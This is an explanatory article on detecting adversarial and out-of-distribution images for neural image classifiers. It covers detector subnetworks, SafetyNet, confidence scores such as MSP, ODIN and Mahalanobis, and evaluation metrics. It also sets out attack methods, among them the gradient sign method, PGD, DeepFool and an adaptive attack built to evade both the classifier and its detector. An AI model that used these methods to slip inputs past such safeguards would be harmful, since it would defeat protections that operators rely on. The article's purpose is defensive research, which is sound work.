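# Detecting adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs with detector subnetworks and confidence scores

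## What the detectors look for and how they are scored

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of 60,000 small colour photographs, assigns each image one of ten labels, such as truck, airplane, cat or dog. The ordinary design has no option to reject an input, so the network also assigns one of these labels to an X-ray, or to a photograph of a truck that somebody has imperceptibly altered so that the output is "cat".

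A detector checks each image that passes through a classifier and flags those whose labels nobody should rely on, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. Researchers have built two main kinds. One is a detector subnetwork, a small neural network that takes the classifier's internal signals as input and is trained to tell altered images from unaltered ones. The other is a formula that reduces the classifier's outputs or internal signals to one number, called a confidence score. Both kinds do very well in some tests and very badly in others, and much of the disagreement over them comes from differences in what the detector had to find in each test and who was trying to evade it.

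### From an image to a score

A classifier network works in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by a matrix, adds constants and, in the common design, replaces negative results with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. Those of the last layer but one usually go by the name of features. The final layer outputs one raw number per class, and these class scores z₁ to z_K are the logits. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

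pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. If three classes have logits of 5, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Adding 2 to the first logit raises the probability of its class to 99.1%.

A classifier can easily give a class a high probability because the exponential in the softmax grows so fast. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class still got an average probability of 91%. They also found that the top probability tends to be lower on mistakes and unfamiliar images than on correct answers. The probability of the predicted class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), can therefore rank images by how suspicious they are, even though it shouldn't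 be read as the actual chance that the prediction is correct.

The detector computes a score s(x) for the image x and flags the image if s(x) is above a threshold τ. Higher scores mean more suspicious, so a confidence score such as MSP is used with its sign reversed. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) count the choice of τ among the basic difficulties of the field.

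### What there is to flag

The simplest case is an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong, such as a cat photographed from an awkward angle and labeled "dog". The image comes from the same distribution as the training data, and its class is one the classifier was trained to recognize. Such errors are common. The CIFAR-10 network used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had an accuracy of 91.5%, so it misclassified about 850 of the 10,000 test images.

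An out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to none of the classes a classifier can choose from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an airplane shown to a classifier that distinguishes only cats from dogs. The network learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, so if the airplane happens to have some of those, the output can be a confident "dog" rather than the fifty-fifty split one might hope for. Researchers call OOD images "near" if they resemble the training classes and "far" if they do not.

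In the standard example of an adversarial image, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda, one of the classes it was trained to recognize, then labels it "gibbon" after a change no human viewer would notice. Ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar images occur without anyone looking for them, but an adversarial image comes from a deliberate search for an error. An attacker whose first attempt sets off the detector can therefore search for another.

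Low confidence alone doesn't catch all of these inputs. Li and colleagues explain that, even for OOD images, uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label is right. A classifier may be unsure whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog, although the image is in-distribution. It may also confidently label an airplane that is out-of-distribution. Confidence is even less reliable for detecting adversarial images because of how attackers make them.

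### How attackers make adversarial images

Early attacks needed a slow optimisation for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived a faster method from linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the output rises most when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the total rise is ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, so about three thousand changes, each too small to see, all raise the output, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

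Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the trick to carry over, with the gradient in the role of the weights:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's parameters and L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. This attack is called the fast gradient sign method. To steer the image towards a particular wrong class t, the attacker uses the loss for t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, the attacked network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so a detector that flags only low-confidence predictions would have missed most of them.

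The number ε is the perturbation budget. In this attack, it limits the largest change to any single pixel, called the L∞ norm. Other attacks limit the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Budgets are often given in units of 1/255, the step between neighbouring brightness levels in a standard digital image, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight levels.

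One big step is crude, since the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and after each step the projection Π brings the image back within the budget by moving any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from random points within the budget, using as many as 100,000 for a single image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. The conjecture concerns only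 the loss that PGD maximizes, though. If the model has a detector and the attacker's loss leaves it out, PGD isn't optimizing the input to evade the detector.

Some attacks search for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier misclassify it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) approximates the classifier around the current image with a linear one, steps to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. In one example, it changed the prediction from whale to turtle with a smaller perturbation than the gradient-sign method needed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, a slower optimisation that balances the size of the change against the attack's success, and noted that the gradient-sign method is designed for speed, not for a minimal change. A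 detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to make the test images.

### What the attacker knows

A detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. Most first tests of a new detector use a fixed attack of this kind, often with test images that the researchers made once and reused.

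A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. The attacker usually trains a substitute on similar data, creates images that fool the substitute, and uses them against the original detector. This relies on transferability, which means that an image that fools one network often fools another.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has perfect knowledge of the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. The attacker can therefore compute the gradients of both and search for an image that defeats them together. An adaptive attack is any attack designed against the complete defence, with or without access to the parameters. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), an early paper on detector subnetworks, already described an adaptive attacker, a "dynamic adversary" with access to the detector's gradient.

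The levels are ordered by how much the attacker knows. If the zero-knowledge attack evades the detector, there is no need to try the others, and a detector that catches a fixed attack has passed only the easiest test. If a white-box attack fails, an attacker with less information should fail too, but this inference depends heavily on the white-box attack being competent.

### Rates and areas

Testers score a detector by running it at a fixed threshold on images they know to be good or bad. The true positive rate is the share of bad images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so detectors are hard to compare by a single pair of rates.

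Most papers therefore sweep the threshold through all its values, plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and report the area under the curve, the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the probability that a detector scores a random bad image as more suspicious than a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score good images as more suspicious than bad ones.

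A second common figure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. The tester moves the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the bad images, then measures the share of good images it also flags. Much of the OOD literature instead treats in-distribution images as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Swapping the classes leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the FPR95.

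AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. The well-known Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that this score has an average AUROC of 87.88% and an average FPR95 of 38.11% over six sets of OOD images. The AUROC sounds respectable, but more than a third of one group falls on the wrong side of the threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) criticizes the standard metrics on similar grounds, because anyone who deploys a detector has to choose one threshold and the usual summaries hide how the scores spread around it.

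These measures can show how well one score carries over from task to task. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested MSP on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. Its AUROC was 0.920 for detecting the networks' own mistakes, 0.890 for detecting photographs of house numbers (a far OOD set called SVHN), and 0.853 for detecting images from CIFAR-100, which look much like those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes. Under a fixed ten-step PGD attack, its AUROC fell to 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255.

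That last figure is far worse than guessing because the attack pushes the wrong class's probability so high that an altered image nearly always looks more trustworthy than a clean one. Reversing the score would catch these images, but it would also accept the house numbers, and an attacker could evade it by stopping at a moderate probability. On the same networks, detection with the Mahalanobis score improved as the attack budget grew, from 0.723 to 0.875, but on CIFAR-100 it was 0.801, below MSP.

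A score that detects OOD images well may also be worse at detecting mistakes, though the difference is less dramatic. On another group of networks, Kalita and Singh found that the energy score, a popular OOD score that combines all the logits, detected mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.784, against 0.876 for MSP. They attribute this to the setup of those networks, which left the logits on an uncalibrated scale. But *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) also found that better OOD detection did not necessarily bring better detection of errors on familiar data. The two tasks can even conflict. All the OOD detectors tested in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) separated OOD images much better from correctly classified CIFAR-10 images than from misclassified ones. Some false alarms in an OOD test are therefore real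 classifier errors, which a user might want flagged.

### Evasion and base rates

For adversarial images the AUROC has a further weakness. An attacker gains nothing from an image that passes the detector if the classifier labels it correctly, and nothing from a mislabelled image that sets off the flag. Evasion requires both at once: the classifier's answer for x′ differs from the true class y, and s(x′) stays at or below τ. (An OOD image has no correct label, so passing unflagged is enough.)

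Besides MSP, Kalita and Singh studied a score that checks whether a prediction survives six mild changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or JPEG compression. They also built an adaptive attack that rewards stability under those changes. With a heavy weight on stability and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the attack reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.09. However, only 6% of these attacks changed the classifier's answer, compared with 98% without the stability term, so at most 6% can have both changed the answer and evaded the detector. A lighter weight was probably better for the attacker, since 70% of attacks changed the answer and the AUROC was 0.67, but we can't tell from these figures how many of those attacks also evaded the detector.

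The AUROC also does not reflect how rare bad images are. Suppose 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them are adversarial. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 of the adversarial images and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so 15% of its 585 alarms are correct. Catching all 100 adversarial images would raise that share only to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 90 would raise it to 48% of 189 alarms.

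Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and reported the area under the precision-recall curve alongside the AUROC. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the proportion of bad images in the test set, which is often about half. In real traffic, the proportion may be far lower than the 1 in 100 assumed above. If 10 of the 10,000 images were adversarial, the better detector, at 1% false positives, would raise about 109 alarms, of which 9 would be correct.

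## Detector subnetworks and their first experiments

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Jan Hendrik Metzen and three colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence found that a small network could detect most of the images in their tests that had been altered with pixel changes invisible to people. This was far from obvious beforehand, because an attacker computes new changes for every image, and they might not have had enough in common for a program to recognize. Several later papers extend the design or attack it.

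### Building the detector

Metzen and colleagues start with an ordinary classifier, which they train in the usual way. They then run one attack on it, once for each training image, so that every image gets an altered twin. The collection is now twice as large, half of it clean (label 0) and half adversarial (label 1). Next they freeze the classifier's weights and attach a small network to one of its layers. This branch takes the activations at that point and outputs a number p between 0 and 1, the probability that the input is adversarial. Finally they train the branch alone, on the doubled collection, to minimize a loss called the cross-entropy:

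J_det(x, t) = −t · log p(x) − (1 − t) · log(1 − p(x))

Here t is the image's label. The loss is near zero when p is close to t and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong label. The classifier's weights stay frozen, so the detector doesn't change the classifier's answers, and the only errors it adds on clean images are false alarms. A defender can also add the detector to a network that someone else has already trained.

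The classifier and the detector were both convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, here 3 × 3, across the image and records the response at every position, which gives one "feature map" per grid. For CIFAR-10, the classifier was a 32-layer residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds its input to its output. Metzen and colleagues trained it on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images and used the other 5,000 to choose the best version. It classified 91.3% of the test images correctly.

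The experiments tested the detector at five attachment points: the image itself, the output of the first convolution, and the outputs of the three groups of five residual blocks that follow. The feature maps keep the image's full 32 × 32 resolution through the first group, then shrink to 16 × 16 in the second and 8 × 8 in the third. The detector has four convolutional layers with 96, 192, 192 and 2 feature maps. It averages each of the last two maps into one number and converts the pair into p, the probability that the input is adversarial. At the earlier attachment points, it also has one or two pooling layers, which shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The detector was trained for 20 passes over the 45,000 images and their adversarial versions.

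### Results on CIFAR-10

The first tests used five fixed attacks: the fast gradient sign method, two versions of the basic iterative method, and DeepFool in the L∞ and L2 norms. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point. One version used the usual L∞ budget, and Metzen and colleagues devised the other, which used an L2 budget. The L∞ budgets ran from 1/255 to 4/255. The L2 budgets ran from 20 to 80 on the same scale of 0 to 255, a typical change of only 0.4 to 1.4 brightness levels in each of the 3,072 values.

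The evaluation set contained every test image and an altered copy of it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector's accuracy was above 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that cut it below 10%. A larger perturbation budget fools the classifier more often but also makes the change easier to detect, so an attack is strong if it greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy while staying hard to detect. The gradient sign method was weak by that standard, DeepFool was strong, and the iterative attacks fell in between. The L2 versions were slightly stronger than the L∞ versions.

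These are good results for invisible changes, but half of the test images were adversarial. If only 1% of images were adversarial, a detector with 90% accuracy on both clean and adversarial images would be correct in about 8% of its alarms. The reported accuracy also includes altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly, so it doesn't measure the rate of successful evasion.

To compare the attachment points, Metzen and colleagues set each attack's budget, where adjustable, to the smallest value that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Attaching the detector at the end of the first group of residual blocks worked best for the gradient sign and iterative attacks. They note that the features there are already more abstract than pixels, while the maps still have their full resolution. Resolution plausibly matters because the perturbation resembles fine noise, which merging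 neighbouring positions tends to cancel. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, removed average pooling from the early layers of their detector for this reason.

The detector worked best against DeepFool when attached at the last attachment point. Metzen and colleagues don't explain why, but DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so its images lie just across a class boundary. Closeness to a boundary should be easiest to detect from the late layers, whose activations nearly determine the logits.

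If the best layer depends on the attack, a defender who doesn't know the attack may prefer to use every layer. *Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) describes a system that puts a separate detector on each intermediate layer and combines their outputs into one result. The system's average accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one dataset and 90.53% on another.

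### Ten classes of ImageNet

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ten randomly drawn classes, including bee, modem, Persian cat and stone wall, both to save computation and to avoid very similar classes, which would have made the attacker's task too easy. This gave them 10,000 training images and 500 test images. For the classifier, they used an existing network, VGG16, restricted to the logits for the ten classes. They attached a somewhat larger detector after its fourth pooling layer and trained it for 500 passes over the training data.

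Detection accuracy was at least 85% in every setting but one. Against the iterative L2 attack at a budget of 400, the smallest of the three L2 budgets, the detector did no better than chance. At VGG16's standard input size of 224 × 224, a budget of 400 is about one brightness level per value.

A detector trained on the same attack at a budget of 1,200 recognized the images made at 400 with 78% accuracy. The activations therefore did contain a usable signal, even though a detector trained directly on those fainter examples had failed to learn it. Metzen and colleagues suspect that the optimizer got stuck in a poor local optimum or on a plateau, and they suggest that another attachment point or other training settings might have worked.

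### Detectors depend on the attack they trained on

A defender seldom knows which attack to expect or how large its budget will be. Metzen and colleagues varied the budget while keeping the attack the same, and found that detectors trained on small changes also caught large ones on both datasets. Detectors trained on large changes mostly missed small ones, although the 78% result is an exception. An attacker who knows only that the defender trained at a large budget can therefore improve the odds of evading detection by using a smaller one.

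Switching to a different attack gave a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, detectors that had trained on the iterative attacks also worked well against the weaker gradient sign method, but training on the gradient sign method did not prepare a detector for the iterative attacks. A detector's accuracy also held up well when the attack stayed the same and only the norm changed. For the ten ImageNet classes, Metzen and colleagues published the full set of accuracies, with each row showing one detector:

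| Trained on | Gradient sign | Iterative L∞ | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative L∞ | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative L2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool L2 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The detector trained on the gradient sign method scored 0.89 on that attack and 0.61, not far above chance, on the L2 version of DeepFool. The detector trained on the L2 version of DeepFool scored 0.84 on the gradient sign method. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors carry over best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

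The results for DeepFool differed between the two datasets, though. On ImageNet, both detectors trained on DeepFool scored at least 0.81 against every attack. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly against the other attacks, while detectors trained on the iterative attacks did fairly well against DeepFool. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible cause is where the detectors were attached. The CIFAR-10 detectors for DeepFool took their input from the last position and the others from the middle one, whereas all the ImageNet detectors used the same layer. The norm also mattered more on ImageNet, where the two iterative detectors scored only 0.61 and 0.74 on each other's attack. Training on the strongest attack is therefore a reasonable first guess for a defender, but it doesn't work in every case.

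The same weakness appeared in other detectors that learn from examples. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) reported that a simple classifier separated adversarial images from clean ones with over 99% accuracy, but did not generalize well. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that a detector trained on gradient-based attacks at one perturbation budget could not detect them at another, especially a smaller one.

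Chen and colleagues tested a detector built on hand-designed image statistics from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. On ImageNet it detected 99.68% of PGD images after training on PGD, but only 65.62% of images from DDN, an attack that makes very slight changes, even after training on DDN itself. When they trained it on one attack and tested it on another, its accuracy was often around 50%. Their own detector, which uses both the pixels and a gradient that reflects the classifier's confidence, did much better on attacks it hadn't been trained on. They included the gradient because attacks that make slight changes tend to leave the classifier unsure of its wrong answer, so low confidence can reveal adversarial images whose pixels look clean.

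### An attack on both networks at once

The tests so far assume an attacker who ignores the detector. Metzen and colleagues also wrote an adaptive attack for someone with full access to both networks. It extends the iterative L∞ attack with a second gradient:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls(xₙ, y)) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det(xₙ, 1)) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the true class y, and J_det(x, 1) is the detector's loss when the correct label is "adversarial". Raising J_cls pushes the image towards a wrong class, and raising J_det lowers p, which makes the detector less likely to flag the image. The weight σ ranges from 0, where the attack uses only J_cls, to 1, where it uses only J_det. Clip keeps every pixel value within the budget.

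Each sign is +1 or −1, so a pixel value moves by the full step α if both gradients point the same way. If they conflict and σ is below 0.5, the value moves by only (1 − 2σ)·α, or a fifth of a step at σ = 0.4, in the direction that fools the classifier. Most of the movement in each step therefore goes into pixels where the same change helps fool both the classifier and the detector. Metzen and colleagues found that the attack worked only with small steps, and used steps of a quarter of a brightness level, compared with a whole level for the ordinary iterative attack.

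They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255, varying σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At high σ an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged, so they counted only altered images that the classifier got wrong. At σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, the ordinary detector's accuracy was close to chance, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly.

To counter this attack, they trained the detector against it. They computed new adversarial images for each small batch of training images instead of preparing them in advance. They altered each image with probability one half, using the detector's current gradient and a σ drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the attack images changed as the detector improved. Training converged without careful tuning, although it could easily have cycled, with the detector losing its ability to detect earlier attacks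 as it learned to detect new ones. The resulting detector stayed above 70% accuracy for every σ.

An accuracy of 70% is clearly better than chance, but if the errors were evenly split, the detector would miss three in ten successful attack images and flag three in ten clean ones. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, and detectors had already proved sensitive to whether the two matched.

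Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hardened detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or the remaining ones may be hard to find by following gradients. If the second reason is the main one, a better search method would remove the protection, and Carlini and Wagner later defeated this type of detector with their own white-box attack. Metzen and colleagues also point out that their adaptive attacker needs a lot of access, since systems often show users the classifier's answer but not the detector's output. Without that access, an attacker can still use a substitute detector.

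### Why such small changes leave a trace

Metzen and colleagues explain their results with an idea from *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Natural images fill only a thin region, often called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes inside that region, but training does little to control where it runs outside. If the boundary tilts until it is almost parallel to the region, every image has a wrong class close by.

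This can happen without hurting accuracy. Suppose, for example, that each image has two coordinates, u and v. One class is centred at u = −1 and the other at u = 1, while v stays near 0 in both, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The boundary u = 0 separates the classes and lies at a distance of 1 from each centre. The boundary u + 20v = 0 separates them almost as well, because 20v is typically only about 0.2, but it passes within 0.05 of both centres. An attacker who starts from the centre at u = 1 can cross it by moving v to about −0.05.

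That attack makes a tiny change, but in a direction where natural images barely vary, so the new v is five standard deviations from its usual value. A detector that checked v would catch the attack. Metzen and colleagues propose that detector subnetworks work similarly, by detecting inputs that lie slightly off the data manifold in the direction of a nearby class boundary.

Tanay and Griffin support the first half of this account with experiments on linear classifiers. They first dispute Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small changes add up in high dimensions. They argue that the classifier's score for the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so the relative effect of the attack stays the same. When they enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before.

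They then built a task with no adversarial images. Each picture was noise on its left half and either plain black or plain white on its right half, and the only way to fool a linear classifier was to change the colour that defined the class. They then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise, so that a classifier could fit all the training data only by memorizing the noise. With regularization, a penalty that discourages this, the classifier's boundary tilted by about 3 degrees from the boundary midway between the class averages. Without it, the tilt was about 87 degrees, and barely visible changes could switch the class. On the handwritten digits, the tilt grew from about 4 to 83 degrees as they weakened the regularization.

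Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that the same mechanism applies to deep networks, because the perturbations look similar. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) uses the tilted boundary to explain some effects of training a classifier on adversarial images, also as a conjecture.

Metzen and colleagues' experiments show that each attack's changes are regular enough for a small network to learn, though they did not measure boundaries or distances from the manifold. This regularity wasn't guaranteed, since many different perturbations can fool the same classifier, and an attack that selected among them irregularly would be hard to detect. The tilted boundary would explain the regularity, but so would the way the attack algorithm works. The gradient sign method, for instance, changes nearly every pixel value by the same amount. Poor transfer between attacks fits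 this second explanation better, because a detector that had learned a general sign of leaving the manifold ought to work against attacks it wasn't trained on. Metzen and colleagues allow for this when they say that transfer depends mainly on whether different attacks select their perturbations in a consistent way.

### SafetyNet

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, started from a different hypothesis about the trace. They proposed that adversarial images produce unusual combinations of active and inactive units in a classifier's late layers. Their detector replaces each late activation with a coarse code, such as 0 or 1 depending on whether it exceeds a threshold. It then compares the whole code c with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial training images:

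f(c) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2w²) + b

The label yᵢ is +1 or −1, training sets the weights aᵢ and the constant b, and w controls how close a stored code must be to have influence. With codes of 0s and 1s, the squared distance is the number of positions where two codes differ. This classifier is a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel. Lu and colleagues hoped that the coarse codes would discard details peculiar to one attack. They also wanted to deny attackers a useful gradient, because a step function is flat almost everywhere and, for small w, the exponential is practically zero unless the code nearly matches a stored one.

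The SafetyNet paper compared its method with a reimplementation of the detector subnetwork. The two performed about equally well when the training and test attacks were the same. When both were trained on an L∞ attack and tested on others, SafetyNet kept more of its accuracy, which independently confirmed that the subnetwork's performance depends on the attack used to train it.

Lu and colleagues then attacked the classifier and detector together and counted the images that were both misclassified and undetected. On CIFAR-10, an adaptive version of DeepFool succeeded with 96% of images against the subnetwork and 22% against SafetyNet. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the rates were 100% and 45%. The subnetwork resisted other attacks on CIFAR-10 better than SafetyNet did. An adaptive L2 attack got 12% of images past the subnetwork and 19% past SafetyNet, and the gradient sign method got 2%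 and 7% past them.

Many of the images that got past SafetyNet had low confidence, so Lu and colleagues added a second check, which rejects an image if the second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability. On CIFAR-10, this check cut DeepFool's success rate to 8% against SafetyNet and 35% against the detector subnetwork, but it also rejected up to 7% more clean images.

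SafetyNet's advantage comes partly from hiding the gradient, which Lu and colleagues call gradient obfuscation. To search for evading images, they had to replace the steps with smooth curves and increase w, and they admit that the smoothed detector can differ significantly from the real one. The low success rates may therefore mean that few evading images exist, or only that this search missed them.

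## Confidence scores tested on images from unknown classes

A detector subnetwork has to train on examples of the images it should detect, and it often misses other kinds. Most confidence scores need no such examples. Each is a formula applied to a trained classifier, and some also use images from known classes for comparison. Researchers developed most of these scores to detect out-of-distribution images.

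### The main scores

The simplest scores use only the logits. With z_max for the largest logit and z_next for the second largest, they are:

MSP(x) = exp(z_max) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

margin(x) = z_max − z_next

energy(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A low value counts as suspicious. (Some papers put a minus sign in front of the energy, which only reverses the direction.)

Suppose one image has logits of 6, 2 and 1, and another has 10, 6 and 5. Both have an MSP of 0.976 and a margin of 4, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither score. Their energy scores are 6.02 and 10.02. If familiar images usually have energy scores around 10, a detector using energy can flag the first image as suspicious, while one using MSP can't separate the two.

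Energy can also be misleading, because for a given largest logit it rises as the classifier becomes less sure. It equals z_max − log(MSP), so for a confident prediction it is close to the largest logit, which some researchers use as a score by itself. Logits of 6, 6 and 6 give an energy of 7.10, so an image the classifier is completely undecided about is scored as more familiar than the one with logits of 6, 2 and 1.

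ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017, keeps the softmax but changes what goes into it. It first divides every logit by a number T, called the temperature:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A high temperature gives the lower logits more influence. At T = 1, logits of 6, 2 and 1 get a higher top probability (0.976) than logits of 6, 2.5 and −5 (0.971). At T = 10 the order reverses, with 0.439 against 0.491, because the very low third logit now counts in the second image's favour. ODIN then makes a small change to the image and computes the top probability again:

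x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ(x; T))

Here ŷ is the predicted class. The gradient sign step makes the classifier more confident in its prediction, the opposite of the step's purpose in an adversarial attack. The method relies on the step raising confidence more for images from known classes than for images from unknown ones, which widens the gap between their confidence scores. It also requires choosing T and ε, which has caused problems in testing.

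The Mahalanobis score uses the features f(x) instead of the logits. The defender computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest average, adjusted for that variation:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

If the features vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance divides each feature's deviation from the class mean by that feature's standard deviation, squares the result, and adds up the squares. A deviation of 0.5 adds only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 1, but it adds 25 where the standard deviation is 0.1. A large total suggests that the image is from an unknown class. A later version, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images together. Another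 common score, KNN, is the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space, so it needs no averages or covariances.

### Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016. They used a small network for MNIST's handwritten digits and a 40-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested each on images from other sources. SUN contains photographs of scenes, Omniglot contains handwritten characters from other alphabets, and notMNIST contains printed letters. The last column gives the average probability of the predicted class on the unfamiliar images.

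| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC (%) | Average top probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |

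The digit classifier gave printed letters an average confidence of 92%, although none of its answers could be right. A random digit still received higher confidence than a random letter 85% of the time, because the classifier was even more confident about most digits. Someone who took these confidences literally and rejected every image below 90% would have accepted many letters.

MSP also separated the network's wrong answers from its right ones on images from known classes. On CIFAR-10 it did so with an AUROC of 93%, even though the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST and 87% on CIFAR-100, where the classifier was much less accurate.

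The OOD results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the familiar images once as the correctly classified test images and once as all the test images. The proportions they report fit the first description better. In the tests against Gaussian noise, familiar images made up 49% of the CIFAR-10 mixture but only 43% of the CIFAR-100 mixture, which is roughly what we would expect if misclassified images were left out. Those images tend to have low confidence, so including them would have made the task harder. The unfamiliar images were also mostly very different from the training data, being either noise or pictures of quite different subjects.

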